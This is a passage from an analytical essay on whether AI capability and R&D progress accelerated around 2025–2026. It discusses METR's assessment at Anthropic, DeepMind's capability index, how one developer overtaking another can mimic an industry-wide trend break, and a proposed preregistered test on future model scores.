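Outsiders can't settle this question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but the cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size.

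Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the high score to more computing power and organisational investment, and one score can't show whether the trend has changed. Companies may also have improved at different times, in which case a single industry-wide trend can be misleading.

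### When one developer overtakes another

The industry's record score can start rising faster even if no developer changes pace. Suppose developer A is at 130 points and gains 8 a year, while developer B is at 120 and gains 16. After 15 months, B overtakes A, and the growth of the record doubles from 8 to 16 points a year. A break test on the record would detect an acceleration, although both developers had improved at a constant rate.

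Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased.

The blogger nostalgebraist applies a version of this argument to the capabilities index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then set most of the records, the whole industry appeared to accelerate. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore sees one acceleration at each company rather than two across the industry.

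Epoch's published scores fit the first part of this account. From September 2024 to the end of 2025, OpenAI set six of the eight records. A rough comparison of the two companies gives:

| Developer | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5 points a year (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 15.0 points a year (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 11.5 points a year (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.9 points a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |

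The growth rate of OpenAI's scores more than tripled, while Anthropic's hardly changed. But each rate uses only two scores, and the interval for Claude 2's score is nearly 20 points wide, so Anthropic's earlier rate is very uncertain.

The objection undermines the inference from METR's estimate to the whole industry, but it doesn't refute the estimate itself, which compares Anthropic's models with earlier ones from the same company. A detector should therefore fit a separate curve for each developer and check whether the breaks occur at the same time. With so few models per company, many of these tests will have little statistical power.

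### A test on models not yet released

New releases could be used to test for a break at a date fixed in advance. Before seeing any more scores, a tester would register the break date (October 2025), the developer, the benchmarks and the competing forecasts. The test should use only public models, so that outsiders can check it.

dprkay's post gives the recent trend for Anthropic in METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15. If Mythos was only a one-off jump, future models should again improve by about 15 points a year. If the acceleration is lasting, they should improve by about 29. Starting from the same score, the forecasts would be 14 points apart after a year, more than twice the width of the 90% interval around a recent score on the public index.

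A jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate would give about 25 points a year. That differs from the forecast without a jump by only four or five points, so one year's releases would not be enough to distinguish the two.
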